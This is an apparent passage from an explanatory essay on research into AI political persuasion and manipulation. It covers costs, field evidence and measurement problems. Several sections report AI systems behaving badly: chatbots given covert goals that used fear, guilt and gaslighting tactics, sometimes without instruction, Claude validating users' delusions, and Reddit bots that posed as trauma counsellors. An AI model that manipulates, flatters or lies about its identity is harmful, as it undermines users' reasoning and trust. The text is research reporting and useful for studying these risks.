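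Eight weeks is also too short to show the effect of using a chatbot for years. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users learn to trust them and become emotionally attached. But a user who notices that her chatbot always finds fault with the same policy might trust it less. Which is more common probably depends on how often the chatbot argues and how well it hides its aim.

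### The cost of a persuaded voter

If attention is scarce, a campaign should consider a conversation's cost as well as its effect. Chen and colleagues compared the costs of chatbots and video advertisements. They first ran two survey experiments, with 10,417 participants in total, and found no evidence that the chatbots (early-2025 or older versions of Claude) were more persuasive than videos of human advocates.

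They then estimated

*cost per persuaded voter = cost of one contact / lasting effect of one contact*

For both methods, Chen and colleagues started from the 5-percentage-point effect that remained about a month after the first experiment. Participants had been told to pay careful attention to the video, which television viewers and YouTube users are unlikely to do, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would survive in a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%.

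The researchers used the lowest answer, which reduces 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one persuaded person per 2,000 views. Practitioners with recent campaign experience suggested a price of $50 per 1,000 views, so each persuaded voter costs $100.

To find people willing to talk to a chatbot, the researchers spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms, and 55 people sent it at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents for running the model. If the chatbot persuaded one person in 20, each persuaded voter would cost $74. The researchers also tried offering people $1 to chat, and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money.

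| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper here because the calculation assumes that they keep all of their experimental effect in the real world, while an advertisement keeps only 1%. If an advertisement instead kept 14%, the experts' median, it would persuade 0.7% of viewers and cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept 14%, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

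People who choose to start a conversation may pay more attention than people waiting for a YouTube video, so 14% could be too low for chatbots, but 100% is probably too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Prolific users seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. The estimate therefore doesn't establish which method is cheaper. The calculation also counts someone as a "persuaded voter" if they give a different answer about college fees for immigrants, even though they may still vote for the same party.

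The figures on scale support the argument about attention more clearly. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, so a campaign that reached all of them would persuade around 5,500 people. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered payment, and 73 of them (0.9%) sent at least two messages. Showing it to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people.

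A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million viewers and persuade 21,000 of them, or 0.05%. Advertising a chatbot could persuade almost the same share of the people who see the advertisement, 0.044%. The chatbot is assumed to have 100 times the video's effect on each person who engages with it, but only about one person in 113 does.

Newer models appear to be more persuasive, but a better argument does not make people more likely to click on an invitation to chat. In a later experiment on the same immigration policy, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign advertisement. If the lasting effect rose in proportion, from 5 points to about 7.5, the cost of persuading an unpaid user from Meta would fall from $74 to about $49.

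### Three million campaign texts

Campaigns don't have to wait for voters to open a chatbot. During the 2026 midterm campaign, some sent text messages that invited voters to reply to an AI system. The Democratic consulting firm Vector Political sent more than 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. That is

*35,000 / 3,000,000 ≈ 1.2%*

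or about one conversation for every 86 texts. Ace Parsi, a Democratic congressional candidate in West Virginia, had slightly more success. His campaign sent 23,000 texts and about 400 people had a conversation, or 1.7%.

If each of Vector's 35,000 conversations had the lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, they would persuade 1,750 people. If each had the immediate effect of Kalla's open conversation, 21 percentage points, they would persuade 7,350, but some of those people would probably return to their earlier views before election day. Under the 2025 assumptions, 3 million views of a YouTube advertisement would persuade 1,500 people, close to the lower estimate for Vector. Under the experts' median estimate, they would persuade 21,000.

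Even 1,750 may be too high. The firm counts conversations, and some campaigns use the system to learn what voters care about, not to change their minds. People who answer a campaign's text may also be committed supporters, whose support can hardly increase, or firm opponents who want to complain. A survey experiment includes many people who would have deleted the text, and they may be easier or harder to persuade than those who reply.

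The same figures show that holding people's attention is less of a problem once they have replied. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. For 35,000 conversations, that would be 3,500 to 7,000 people, far fewer than the firm texted but with much more time for argument than an advertisement allows. The claim comes from a company that sells the service, and an hour of texting may include long gaps between messages, but the voters were not being paid to stay.

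### Looking for influence in elections

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world. Tadepalli reasons that if chatbots were as powerful in politics as they are in experiments, campaigns and governments should be using them with visible results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has also found little evidence so far that anyone is using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale, but warns that this may change.

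The 2026 US midterms offer some evidence from outside experiments. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 AI-generated ads backed by more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Most of the sponsors were Republican, but the Democrats won by a wide margin. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released an AI-generated video of his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon, but Talarico won the race.

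Foreign operations struggled to find an audience. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that an operation must first reach people, and that most small ones probably fail to do so.

However, this is weak evidence about chatbots, because a fabricated video or a fake account works differently from a system that can answer a voter's objections. A candidate's defeat also does not show that his advertisements had no effect, since he might have lost by more without them. A shift of one percentage point would be almost impossible to see in a landslide. Another researcher told CNA that some operations may also have gone undetected.

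Campaigns may not have had time to learn how to use the technology. Katie Harbath, a consultant who previously worked at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns still seemed to be experimenting with it. Tadepalli's argument will be stronger if campaigns keep using chatbots for several elections and researchers still find no effect.

### When a small effect could matter

Critics of this view can reply, as Naaman did about autocomplete, that a small average effect matters if it applies to enough people. One percentage point of 100 million users is a million people. They would already be using the chatbot for other purposes, so no advertisement would be needed to recruit them.

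But Kalla's 1-point effect doesn't translate directly into a million votes for one side. His chatbot argued against whatever each participant already thought, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. If both groups were equally large and moved equally far, total support would stay the same. To shift an election, a chatbot would have to push all its users toward the same side, and it could then win over only those who started on the other side.

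Suppose 2 million of a state's 5 million voters use the same chatbot. If half of these users oppose a policy and the chatbot covertly argues for it, a 1-point effect changes the minds of 10,000 people. If one in five of them changes their vote as a result, the chatbot has moved 2,000 votes. That could decide an extremely close race but would not change the result of most. The calculation assumes that no rival chatbot or ordinary campaign pushes those voters back before election day.

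Present-day slant doesn't clearly push users in a common direction. In the CITP Blog audit, the slant towards the user's own party averaged only 0.10 standard deviations, and it ran in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans. Such slant might make each side firmer in its views without giving either an advantage.

An operator could deliberately push every user in the same direction. Chen and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that, as people come to rely on AI systems for political information, a malicious actor who gained control of a widely used system could run a mass persuasion campaign through it. They are more worried about this than Chen, Kalla and their co-authors were in 2025. The actor would not need to pay $3.68 for each conversation, although users would still have to raise the subject.

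## The view that the method of influence matters more than its size

Kalla's covert chatbot barely changed anyone's opinions, but its users might still feel wronged if they learned that an apparently neutral assistant had spent eight weeks arguing against their views. Many philosophers, and some researchers at AI companies, therefore judge influence by how it works as well as by how much it changes people's opinions. Suppose a chatbot shows a woman accurate figures on the cost of a railway, and her support for it falls by 40 points. She has no complaint, and may be glad to have the figures. Another chatbot lowers a man's support by only 1 point, but he does have a complaint, because it invented a quotation from the railway's chief engineer.

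People who hold this view can accept that size matters too, since a lie that changes a million votes is worse than one that changes none. But they deny that a treatment effect alone shows whether the influence was wrong. To apply the view, they need to distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion, and philosophers have found that distinction hard to define.

### Four accounts of manipulation

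The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) objects to the common view that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking about it would clearly do this. But the view leaves out most guilt trips, because people who give in to them have usually thought about what to do. If "bypassing" instead covers every nonrational influence, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing smartly for an interview, which few people would call manipulative.

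Some philosophers define manipulation as deliberately interfering with someone's ability to respond to reasons. This can involve using the person's own reasoning against them. For example, a seller who shows a buyer only the favourable inspection reports relies on the buyer to draw the sensible conclusion from them.

Another account defines manipulation as hidden influence. In an especially influential version, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define hidden influence as influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This definition fits framing well, but it excludes manipulation that is open about its method and aim, such as a teenager nagging his parents for a phone.

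The trickery account defines manipulation as getting someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. Attention is faulty if the person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with false suspicions, is the standard example. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails too. Nagging is again a problem, because a parent who gives in to it may have no false beliefs.

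The pressure account explains nagging better than the trickery account does. It places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. For example, a doctor might make clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Most supporters of this account claim only that some manipulation works by pressure, since a well-told lie exerts none. Other philosophers combine the two accounts and define manipulation as either trickery or pressure.

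### A misleading argument and a slanted assistant

These accounts lead to different conclusions about the kinds of influence that AI researchers study. For example, a chatbot might give a user 37 true claims against rent control and leave out every finding that supports it. A writing assistant might suggest only phrases that criticise it.

| Account | Is the one-sided list of facts manipulative? | Is the slanted autocomplete manipulative? |
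|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Not if the user weighs the claims; yes if the selection is meant to stop her from weighing both sides | Not if the writer judges each phrase; yes if the selection is meant to narrow what he considers |
| Hidden influence | Partly, because she sees the claims but not the omissions | Yes, unless he notices the slant |
| Trickery | Yes, if she is meant to take the list for the whole picture | Yes, if the assistant is meant to draw too much of his attention to one side |
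| Pressure | Hardly, unless the number of claims wears her down | No, because ignoring a suggestion costs him nothing |

In both cases, most of the judgments that manipulation occurred depend on somebody's intention. On many of these accounts, a commercial assistant with an accidental slant would not be manipulating anyone, even if it affected writers exactly as a deliberately slanted one would.

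El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative outputs instead of manipulative agents. A manipulative output must be likely to influence people, and it must exploit cognitive biases or misrepresent information in a way likely to damage the quality of their decisions. The definition doesn't require anyone to intend the damage. Their list of persuasive mechanisms includes framing, default options and cherry-picking, so it covers both the chatbot and the writing assistant. They rank such changes to the choice environment as less risky than deception or gaslighting but riskier than personalisation.

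Some slant can be unavoidable. A surgeon describing an operation to a patient, for example, has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a passenger in a crowded subway car, who can't avoid bumping into people but isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door. By the same reasoning, a developer can't excuse a deliberate slant on the grounds that some slant is unavoidable. This doesn't settle which emphasis a developer should choose when none is neutral.

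### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two ways persuasion can hurt people. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy or reasoning, and on their account manipulation causes it even if nothing bad follows. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. Rational persuasion can also cause outcome harm. For example, sound reasons may persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal when neither side knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

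Process harm counts against an act but does not always make it wrong overall. For example, most people would forgive someone who exaggerated a danger to get a stubborn neighbour out of a burning house.

Developers have practical reasons to focus on the process of influence rather than its outcomes. Outcomes vary from person to person, so a chatbot's advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Developers can inspect a model's replies before release but can't follow what every user does with them. Manipulation also makes bad outcomes more likely, because people make worse choices when something interferes with their reasoning.

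El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client about his body in the same conversation. They also say that even a sound argument does not count as rational persuasion if the listener cannot understand its technical language. This reasoning could extend to a chatbot that makes far more claims than its user has time to consider, even if each claim is clear.

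### Counting manipulative tactics

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to measure process and outcome separately. They report nine studies on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. About two thirds of the participants chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. The rest read information cards that also favoured one side.

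The researchers gave the chatbot a covert goal in two conditions. In one, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they named no tactics and told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. A language model then checked the public policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning other people or groups
- making someone doubt their environment
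- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one of these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. The 8.8% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Gemini still had instructions to win people over, but it suggests that an operator may get manipulation without asking for it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a similar finding by Sabour and colleagues, whose chatbots steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions after receiving only a hidden objective.

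Using tactics more often did not reliably bring more success. On public policy, both chatbots changed more opinions than the cards did, but the two chatbots did not differ significantly on any outcome, although one used tactics more than three times as often. On other topics, instructions to manipulate did have some effect. More people became firmer in a view they already leaned towards on investment, and more people switched sides on health. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so these gains can't be compared with how often the model used them.

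Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it used these appeals, and more likely where it maligned others or made the user doubt their environment. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons they made, and a chatbot may appeal to guilt because the user is already resisting.

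The public policy result is a good reason to examine methods directly. The two chatbots had similar effects on opinion, so anyone who looked only at opinion change would have judged them equally harmful or harmless and missed a large difference in how they treated people. The result doesn't show that manipulative tactics are useless, since a non-significant difference may still be real. The two conditions may have differed in honesty as well as tactics.

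Success also depended on the audience. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

Developers can test for attempts at manipulation more cheaply without human participants. Some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) check whether a model refuses to persuade unethically, and others have it talk to a simulated user. Akbulut and colleagues point out that manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their mind, which such tests can't show. Simulated users may also distort the count of attempts. When the researchers generated artificial dialogues on public policy, manipulative tactics were more frequent than in the conversations with people.

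### Classifying real conversations

Researchers can also look for harmful patterns in conversations that people started for their own reasons. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for what they call disempowerment, when a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values.

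For instance, a chatbot might tell someone deciding whether to support a development project that a forest is degraded scrubland, which would distort her view of reality. If she knew what the forest was worth but let the chatbot write her public comment, and the comment misstated her position, the chatbot would distort only her action.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation for its potential to cause such distortions, from none to severe. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion about a government plot. The potential for distortion of any kind was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development.

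The chatbots distorted beliefs mostly by validating what users already suspected, which they did much more often than inventing facts. Users seemed to like this, since in a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of positive ratings than usual. These cases fit poorly with the philosophical accounts, because the user asks for reassurance and the chatbot needs no hidden aim to give it. Still, a person who becomes convinced of a plot through repeated flattery hasn't reached that belief by a good process.

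Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for distortion because a transcript doesn't show what someone believed beforehand or did afterwards. They also searched the moderate and severe cases for signs of actual distortion, such as a user who adopted a conspiracy theory and cancelled subscriptions or ended a relationship because of it. They found such signs in 0.048% of all conversations. They consider this probably a lower bound, since many users never return to report what happened. But the study had no control group, so some of these users might have come to the same beliefs anyway.

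The ratings are less certain than they may appear. More than 95% were within one level of a human rater's judgement, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "mild" rating as agreeing with a "moderate" one. Several of the main results depend on the distinction between those two levels.

### The covert accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-controlled accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers did not tell users that the accounts were automated. For each post, language models wrote sixteen possible replies, and another model chose one to publish. In one condition, the system also inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from earlier posts and tailored the reply to them.

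Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the tactics in each of the 1,532 comments that moderators later released.

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the other person | 93.3% |
| Citing outside sources as authority | 74.8% |
| Claiming authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referring to a social identity, such as the other person's age or politics | 46.1% |
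| Claiming an identity of its own | 42.9% |
| Using vivid cases to suggest that something is common | 43.8% |
| Dismissing or suppressing contrary evidence | 24.4% |

Some of these labels describe ordinary debate. People post on r/ChangeMyView to hear disagreement, and citing sources is usually good practice. The claims of personal experience are different, because an AI system that writes as a trauma counsellor or a survivor is lying about itself, and people can object to that without a theory of manipulation.

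Jaidka and Ahmed compare these rates with earlier studies of human comments on the same forum. In those studies, most comments claimed no authority, and positive and negative responses were about equally common. Human replies to the same posts would be a better comparison, because the AI system may have chosen posts that invite more disagreement.

People condemned the experiment mainly for its methods. The researchers had not obtained consent from the forum's users, whose rules banned undisclosed automation. The accounts impersonated professionals and people with traumatic histories, and the system profiled users without permission. Critics also doubted the scientific value, since the researchers couldn't be sure the accounts had argued with people rather than other bots. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts,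 and the principal investigator received a formal warning. The experiment had already ended when the researchers first contacted the moderators in March 2025, though people often describe it as halted.

None of these objections depends on how many people changed their minds. The accounts received some deltas, which users award to comments that change their view. But the released comments have no comparison group, so they can't show whether the false identities persuaded anyone an honest account would not have.

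### Contested labels and missing effects

Critics can object that researchers who count manipulative tactics are only counting their own judgements. An appeal to fear is manipulative if it exaggerates a danger, but a chatbot that warns someone about a real risk of flooding may frighten her for good reason. To label the appeal correctly, a rater has to know how serious the danger is. Similarly, guilt is appropriate if the person is about to do something seriously wrong, so a rater has to judge how wrong the act is.

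Definitions of manipulation also differ. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines it as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective. By that definition, both of Google's chatbots manipulated people in every conversation, even when they used none of the eight tactics. The paper measures manipulation by changes in belief, which honest evidence could also cause.

A list of tactics can also miss influence that matters. Google's list omits cherry-picking and slanted wording, so a calm chatbot that made 37 true but one-sided claims would appear free of manipulation, as would an assistant that suggested only one side's phrases. The list is most useful for finding crude tactics, which a skilled persuader may not need.

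High agreement between raters doesn't solve this problem, because people can apply a questionable definition consistently. In the Reddit study, the model agreed with two human raters on about 95% of labels for cognitive biases, but the researchers had used the same sample to improve their instructions, so agreement on new comments would probably be lower. The label for emotional reasoning caused the most disagreement, because most of the comments were emotional and the human raters were more willing than the model to call them biased.

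The critics are also right that a transcript alone rarely shows that anyone changed their mind. But this objection is weaker against a view about how people are treated, because an attempted deception can be wrong even if it fails. Some labels are also much less open to dispute than others. Researchers can check whether a statistic is false or a speaker has invented a profession more reliably than they can judge whether an appeal to guilt went too far. The *Science* study, for example, found that the instructions that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate.

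Researchers could learn more about the effect of such a lie by randomly assigning people to one of two chatbots that make the same case. One chatbot would claim a false professional identity, and the other would say that it is an AI system. Researchers could tell participants the truth afterwards.

### What companies and the EU restrict

Some AI companies now include manipulation in their safety documents. Google reported results on harmful manipulation in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro (a public summary of the model's properties and tests) and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related concepts in public documents. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, OpenAI's January 2025 usage policies restrict disinformation and fake online engagement. The policies also require operators to tell users when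 they are dealing with an automated system, a rule the Reddit accounts would have broken.

European law considers both the method and the result. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make informed decisions. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the ban applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

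An assistant that nudged people's views on standardised testing would therefore probably not break the ban. A prosecutor would have to show that it distorted people's behaviour and that significant harm was at least likely, and a small change in survey answers would not prove either. Many small effects might add up to serious harm to society, but this would be hard to prove in any particular case.

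Experiments can't easily supply the missing evidence because researchers aren't allowed to expose participants to significant harm, which is why Akbulut and colleagues used invented investment funds and supplements. A company that wants to set a limit before releasing a model could cap the rate of manipulative tactics, but that might do little to reduce the model's influence. Capping persuasion instead would also penalise a chatbot that changes minds with accurate evidence.

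## Does a changed survey answer show a changed belief?

A company that wanted to limit its chatbot's persuasiveness would first have to measure it, and nearly all the measurements described so far are survey answers. Suppose a man rates his support for rent control at 40, talks to a chatbot that defends it, and then answers 55. He may have changed his mind, but he may also have guessed what the researchers wanted or picked a number carelessly. A control group can show that the conversation raised the ratings of people like him, but not which of these things happened.

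### Other reasons for a different answer

Demand effects have worried experimenters since the 1960s. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) traces the idea to Orne, who argued in 1962 that participants try to be "good subjects" and help confirm the hypothesis. If the man in the example does this, the study will record his politeness as persuasion.

Survey participants' wish to look consistent often hides an AI's influence on their beliefs, but it can also exaggerate that influence. Someone who answered 40 may not want to admit ten minutes later that an AI persuaded him to move to 55. A participant who has just written an essay in favour of standardised testing with an assistant's help may feel that her survey answer should match it.

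A conversation can also change a survey answer by bringing a topic to mind, without teaching the person anything. After ten minutes of talk about rents, a person may judge a housing policy by its effect on rents, then judge it by something else a week later. In experiments on explicit argument, this effect is an alternative explanation for a changed answer. It is close to what researchers expect to find in experiments on framing, where the open question is whether the change lasts beyond the conversation.

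Careless answers mostly shrink the measured effect of persuasion rather than create a false one. If one in five participants in each group picks numbers at random, a true effect of 10 points is measured as 8. The share of careless participants depends heavily on where researchers recruit them. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) used six quality checks in surveys on two recruitment platforms. About 12% of participants from Lucid failed at least two checks, compared with about 1% of those from Prolific.

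### When to ask for the first opinion

The experiments differ in when they measured opinions. The 2023 autocomplete experiment measured them only after the exposure, most of the chatbot experiments measured them just before and just after it, and the second autocomplete experiment of 2026 measured them weeks before and again afterwards.

To gain precision from a baseline question, researchers use the first answer to predict each person's final answer, and then compare the groups on what the prediction leaves unexplained. If *r* is the correlation between baseline and final answers, then

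*share of variance left = 1 − r²*

With a correlation of 0.8, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.64, or 36% of the original. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the interval shrinks to 60% of its former width. In the earlier example of a 10-point effect with 50 people in each group, the interval ran from about −1 to 21. With a baseline, it would run from about 3 to 17, and researchers could rule out an effect of zero.

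Subtracting the baseline answer from the final answer is less efficient than adjusting for the baseline in a regression. If the two answers have equal variance and correlation *r*, their difference has 2(1 − *r*) times that variance, which is more than the final answer has on its own when *r* is below 0.5.

| Correlation between baseline and final answer | Variance left after adjustment | Variance left after subtraction | People needed instead of 1,000, with adjustment |
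|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 20% | 190 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 40% | 360 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 80% | 640 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 120% | 840 |

These figures agree with earlier work by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, which Jordan and colleagues set out to test. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a study needs around 1,000 people without a baseline, or about 200 to 600 with one, depending on the correlation.

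Asking weeks earlier gives people time to forget their first answer, but it loses some of this precision. Opinions and events change in the meantime, so the correlation between the two answers will usually be lower. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.7, adjustment leaves 51% of the variance. Some people will also not return for the experiment, but this doesn't make the groups less comparable if researchers assign people to groups only after they return.

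Even a baseline answer can reflect what participants expect to happen next. In the second experiment in Walter (2025), *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, the recruitment platform's rules required him to tell some participants that they would talk to another person about immigration. Before any conversation began, these participants differed from the rest in how they felt about their opponents, how far they thought opponents shared their moral values, and how willing they were to compromise, but not in their opinions on immigration.

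### Does a first answer commit people?

For years, many researchers avoided baseline questions because they feared that people would stick to their first answer. Clifford and colleagues found no such bias in six experiments, and by January 2025 at least 88 studies had cited them to justify asking twice. Jordan and colleagues then ran a much larger test, giving six well-known experiments to 13,163 US adults from three sources. For each person and experiment, they randomly chose whether to ask once or twice.

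In 16 of the 18 comparisons, the effect was smaller when participants answered the question both before and after the treatment than when they answered only after it. One experiment told some people that foreign aid makes up only about 1% of the federal budget. Among Prolific participants, this information raised support for foreign aid by 11.1 points out of 100 when they answered only afterward and by 6.8 points when they also answered beforehand.

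In three of the six experiments, separate groups saw different information, as in AI persuasion studies. All nine comparisons from these experiments showed a reduction, of 10% to 56%, although only three were statistically significant individually. The results don't show whether people wanted to look consistent or whether the first question had made them think about the subject.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. Whether it does depends on sample size, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a baseline question lowers the invented 10-point effect to 7.5. With 50 people per group, adding the baseline reduces the typical error of the estimate from 5.6 points to 4.2. With 500 people per group, it increases the typical error from 1.8 points to 2.7.

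With almost 77,000 participants, the *Science* study hardly needed a baseline for precision. The baseline served other purposes, such as measuring how far people who initially disagreed moved. If the bias carries over to chatbots, the persuasion figures from such studies are more likely to be too low than too high. The bias may be weaker with chatbots, because a nine-minute conversation is harder to disregard than a single sentence about foreign aid.

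Clifford and colleagues also asked participants whether their opinions had changed. In an experiment with 965 students, many who gave a different second answer said their opinion was the same. Some may have changed their opinion without noticing. Others may have held the same view throughout but given slightly different numbers for it, as people do on any fine-grained scale.

### Telling participants what researchers expect

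Demand effects are hard to observe directly, because few participants will admit to giving the answer they thought was wanted. Mummolo and Peterson approached the problem from the other side and deliberately revealed the purpose of a study to some of the participants. If people try to please researchers, those who know the hypothesis should confirm it more strongly:

*demand effect = treatment effect among informed people − treatment effect among uninformed people*

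Mummolo and Peterson varied what participants knew about the researchers' hypothesis in five surveys with more than 12,000 participants, using well-known experiments from political science. In one experiment, people read about a white supremacist group's request to hold a rally. Some read an article that only described the request, and others read one that stressed the group's right to free speech. Before reading, some participants received a hint about the hypothesis, some were told it explicitly, and the rest received no extra information. In other experiments, the researchers told some people to expect one result and others to expect the opposite.

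Telling participants the hypothesis did not make them more likely to confirm it. In the only result close to statistical significance, informed participants were less likely to behave as predicted, and this did not recur in a second survey. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. The bonus produced detectable demand effects in some experiments, but not on average across all of them.

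One explanation is that participants were barely reading. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) raises this possibility in a discussion of Sood's work on noisy online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson's check gives it some support. Without extra information, 33% of participants picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Stating the hypothesis explicitly raised that share by only 14 percentage points in the rally experiment and 19 in one about news sources. So fewer than one in five participants learned the hypothesis from the statement, and a demand effect of 5 points among them would have shifted the average by less than 1 point.

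Inattention is a problem in ordinary surveys, but Mummolo and Peterson point out that it is also reassuring, because people who haven't noticed the hypothesis can't act on it. This is less reassuring in a study where people spend several minutes exchanging messages with a chatbot that argues for a view, since they are more likely to notice what is being tested.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, use a related method to put limits on the problem. They deliberately signal to participants which behaviour they hope to see, in one direction or the other. The answer people would give without any signal should then lie somewhere between the two results. Across 11 standard tasks, these bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with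 the threat, and that bounds work well where doubts remain.

### Why chatbots may create more demand

De Quidt and colleagues mostly used tasks about money. According to the World Bank's *More experimenter demand effects*, they measured attitudes to time, risk and uncertainty among 19,000 people, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants may lose money if they change a financial choice to please a researcher, but not if they move a slider about rent control from 40 to 55.

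A persuasive chatbot also constantly gives participants cues about which answer is wanted, which online surveys had removed. In the laboratory, participants picked up much of what researchers wanted from talking to them, and Mummolo and Peterson expect weaker demand effects online because nobody is there to give such cues. Walter told his chatbot to present one answer clearly as the best and to behave so that participants would like it. A polite person might agree with it just to end the conversation on friendly terms. The pressure could also lower the estimated effect if it made stubborn people refuse to agree.

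Random assignment doesn't remove this pressure, because only the treatment group experiences it. In Mummolo and Peterson's design, some people in both the treatment group and the control group learned the hypothesis. Researchers could do the same in AI studies, for instance by telling half of each group that the chatbot is expected to change minds and the other half that it is expected to fail. If the measured effect were the same in both halves, eagerness to help the researchers could not explain much of it. But this design would not detect participants' wish to please the chatbot itself.

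Until somebody runs such tests, effect size is a rough guide. Kalla's openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, nearly three times the average bound. The survey effects in the 2023 autocomplete experiment were about 0.2, and the effect of GPT-4o's default history summary, compared with Wikipedia, was 0.14. A typical demand effect could account for much of the autocomplete result and all of the summary result. But those two studies gave participants less reason to suspect that anyone wanted a particular answer, so the larger effects come from the studies with more obvious aims.

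### Hiding the purpose

Most researchers try to prevent demand effects instead of measuring them. Distractor questions on unrelated subjects make the important question less conspicuous and put time between the treatment and the answer. Cover stories go further by giving participants a false or partial account of the study. Mummolo and Peterson describe an experiment on racial attitudes in which researchers told participants that the study was about "people and places in the news".

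Suspicion probes are questions at the end of a study about what participants thought it was for. Mummolo and Peterson used one that asked participants to choose from a list of possible hypotheses. 33% chose correctly, but random guessing among six or seven options would produce about 15%. A probe also can't show when someone thought of the purpose, which may have been only when she saw the list, after she had given her opinion.

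Dropping everyone who correctly guessed the study's topic can bias the comparison between groups. People who argued with a chatbot about taxes will guess that the study was about taxes more often than people who talked about travel. Dropping the correct guessers therefore removes more people, and different kinds of people, from the treatment group than from the control group. It is safer to report how many people in each group guessed correctly.

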